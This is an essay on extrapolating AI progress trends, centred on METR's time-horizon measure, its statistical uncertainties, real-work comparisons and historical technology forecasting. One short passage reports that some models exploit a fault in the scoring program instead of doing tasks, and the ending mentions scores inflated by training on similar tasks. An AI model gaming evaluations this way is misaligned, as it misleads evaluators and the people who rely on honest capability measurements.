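Developers get more compute by buying more chips, using better chips and training for longer. Chips improve too slowly to produce a rapid rise on their own, so most of it has to come from larger budgets. Suppose a run costs $1 million and chips provide 30 percent more computation per dollar each year. Keeping to the 3.4-month doubling for five years would raise the cost of a run to about $55 billion, compared with $280 million for a six-month doubling. In 2012 researchers were still training on one or two graphics processors, so they had a one-time opportunity to multiply their compute many times before the cost became noticeable.

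The slower trend also depends on money. A forecaster can examine that condition directly by asking who would pay for a training run ten times larger and whether there would be enough chips and electricity for it, which the straight line on the chart doesn't show.

### METR's time horizon

The most influential trend in AI today comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and calculates it as follows:

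1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR times them. Where no measured time is available, someone estimates how long the task would take.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for a task.
4. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR plots h against the model's release date on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line.

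A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours or that it is reliable on tasks of that length. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h/4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours, but the 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the included models go. The last two columns show each trend extended from a horizon of 16 hours.

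| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 111 hours | 770 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 278 hours | 4,800 hours |

After two years, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about five weeks of full-time human work, and the fastest gives well over two years. If horizons had grown at one steady rate, only noise would make the results differ by start date. Either growth has sped up or something about the measurement makes it look that way.

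The measurement could explain some of the difference. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Poleg reports a later fit, with models up to April 2026, that gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023.

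### Few long tasks

The newest models have the least certain horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None takes over 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours and the original set contained only 14 tasks in that range.

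In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and raised the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the correction and tries out other reasonable choices. Its results for Claude Opus 4.6 are:

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon |
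|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model has a better record but a shorter horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. With almost no long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve puts the halfway point at a longer task length.

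*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so all five estimates are compatible with it. Lee concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

Scores also depend on how METR handles cheating. Some models exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them. If a model cheats often, its horizon depends heavily on what the reviewers count as cheating.

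METR (2026) is a reply to critics and enthusiasts by one of the original paper's main authors. He agrees that the horizons are imprecise, and says he has no idea whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he defends the long-run slope because the horizons span several factors of ten. Doubling every model's horizon would move the line up on a log scale without making it steeper.

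That defense is weaker if the errors mainly affect the newest models, as the noise adjustment does. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023. Reaching 12 hours by February 2026 requires a doubling every 142 days, while reaching 5 hours 20 minutes requires one every 168 days. Uncertainty in the latest measurements can therefore account for a moderate change in the slope, but growth is still rapid under every choice in the table.

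### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new task set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

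These figures allow a rough test of the earlier doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the slow rate predicts a horizon of 25 hours for GPT-6 Astra, the middle rate 37 and the fast rate 62. If a work week means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the middle rate's prediction was closest. The test is rough because the two measurements used different tasks and the starting point could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, but growth had clearly not stopped.

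The results were much worse on work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which tasks the trend covers

Critics have long argued that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of how hard a task is for a machine. METR concedes part of this. In follow-up work, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. On another set of software tasks, OpenAI found no relation between a task's price and a model's success rate, although a higher price should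 usually mean more hours of work.

Data from real work can now test the criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. METR's curve, fitted to the two success rates for each month, gives approximate horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
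| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's rate, but starts from a much lower level. The 80 percent horizon hardly changes. The curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80 percent figures extend it to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

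Some of that gap arises because an expert who knows the code may finish in minutes what takes METR's contractors hours. Naam notes that estimates of this effect go as high as tenfold, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam is right that the benchmark is a poor guide to how long a task one can safely hand over. But OpenAI's numbers do not support the stronger claim that progress on real work is slow by every measure, since success on its longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

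### What keeps the horizon growing

METR's trend has continued while developers were using more compute and devoting a growing share of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and math. *METR time horizons* links the fast growth to this shift and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending. The argument resembles the one about early compute growth, because a share of spending can rise from 1 percent to 50 percent only once. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not show that slowdown yet.

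The use of AI in research is another changing condition, and it could make the trend steeper. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

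Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement and that growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

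If better models speed up the research that produces better models, the rate of growth rises with capability. The same kind of assumption sent the population formula to infinity. METR's original analysis found that a steady exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a curve with a rising growth rate. A curve that levels off also fitted poorly, but METR points out that early data can't show where such a curve would flatten. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the broader claim in its title.

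Forecasts depend heavily on this choice of curve. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changing the setting for how quickly doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The population case suggests tracking the feedback directly, by measuring how much each new model speeds up research, instead of waiting for the horizon's trend to change.

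### Forecasting from past data

A forecaster can test a type of trend on many technologies at once. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies. For each of a series of years, the researchers fitted the formulas to the data up to that year, forecast later costs and recorded the errors. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total amount ever produced, gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was almost as accurate.

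Wright's law and Moore's law did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as production^(−w), cost falls as e^(−gwt), which is exponential in time. The two laws are therefore hard to distinguish from the data until total production stops growing, when Wright's law predicts that cost will stop falling and Moore's law predicts that it will continue to fall. The same problem arises with AI, because a scaling law combined with steady growth in compute would produce a smooth curve over time.

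Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk that moves by a fixed average amount each year, plus noise. When each year's noise is independent, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error with variance of about

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the yearly noise. The first term is the noise still to come, and the second comes from misjudging the average rate. In tests on 53 technologies, a version that allowed for correlated noise described the actual errors well. Few AI forecasts come with an error range of this kind.

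For a forecast two years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 2σ from two years of data and 1.6σ from seven. Using the shorter record therefore increases the error by only about 25 percent if the underlying rate is constant. But if the rate has changed, the longer record can give a much worse forecast, because it includes data from before the change.

The same test applies to METR's trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of seven months, which gives 3.3 hours for February 2026. The measured horizon was 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR describes predictions made in January 2026 that seemed much too conservative a month later.

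The long-run slope also implied that models would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, they would reach that level in October 2027 even with a doubling time of 196 days. For software tasks with checkable answers, the faster rates fit the record better so far, but the record is a single series with only a few independent steps.

### Did Moore's law fulfill itself?

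Moore's law, which people often cite as proof that an exponential trend can last, survived partly because Gordon Moore changed its doubling time. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

It may also have lasted because people planned around it. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps that set out what each future generation of chips would require, and suppliers designed their machines to be ready on schedule. Each company had good reason to keep to the schedule if it expected its rivals to do so.

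Expectation alone can't explain the trend, though, because many of the technologies in Nagy's collection improved exponentially without a roadmap. Processor clock speeds also stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot, even though the industry wanted them to keep rising. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that keeping up the doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The roadmap helped coordinate the effort, but the trend lasted only where physics allowed it and someone paid for the additional work.

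METR's chart may be acquiring a similar role. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies competing over their time-horizon scores and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers, hoping to keep the line rising. That spending can make the forecast come true. But while a chip's components can be counted, METR's horizon depends on a sample of tasks whose topics are public. A company could raise its score by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally, and its models would then improve more on the chart than in ordinary work.
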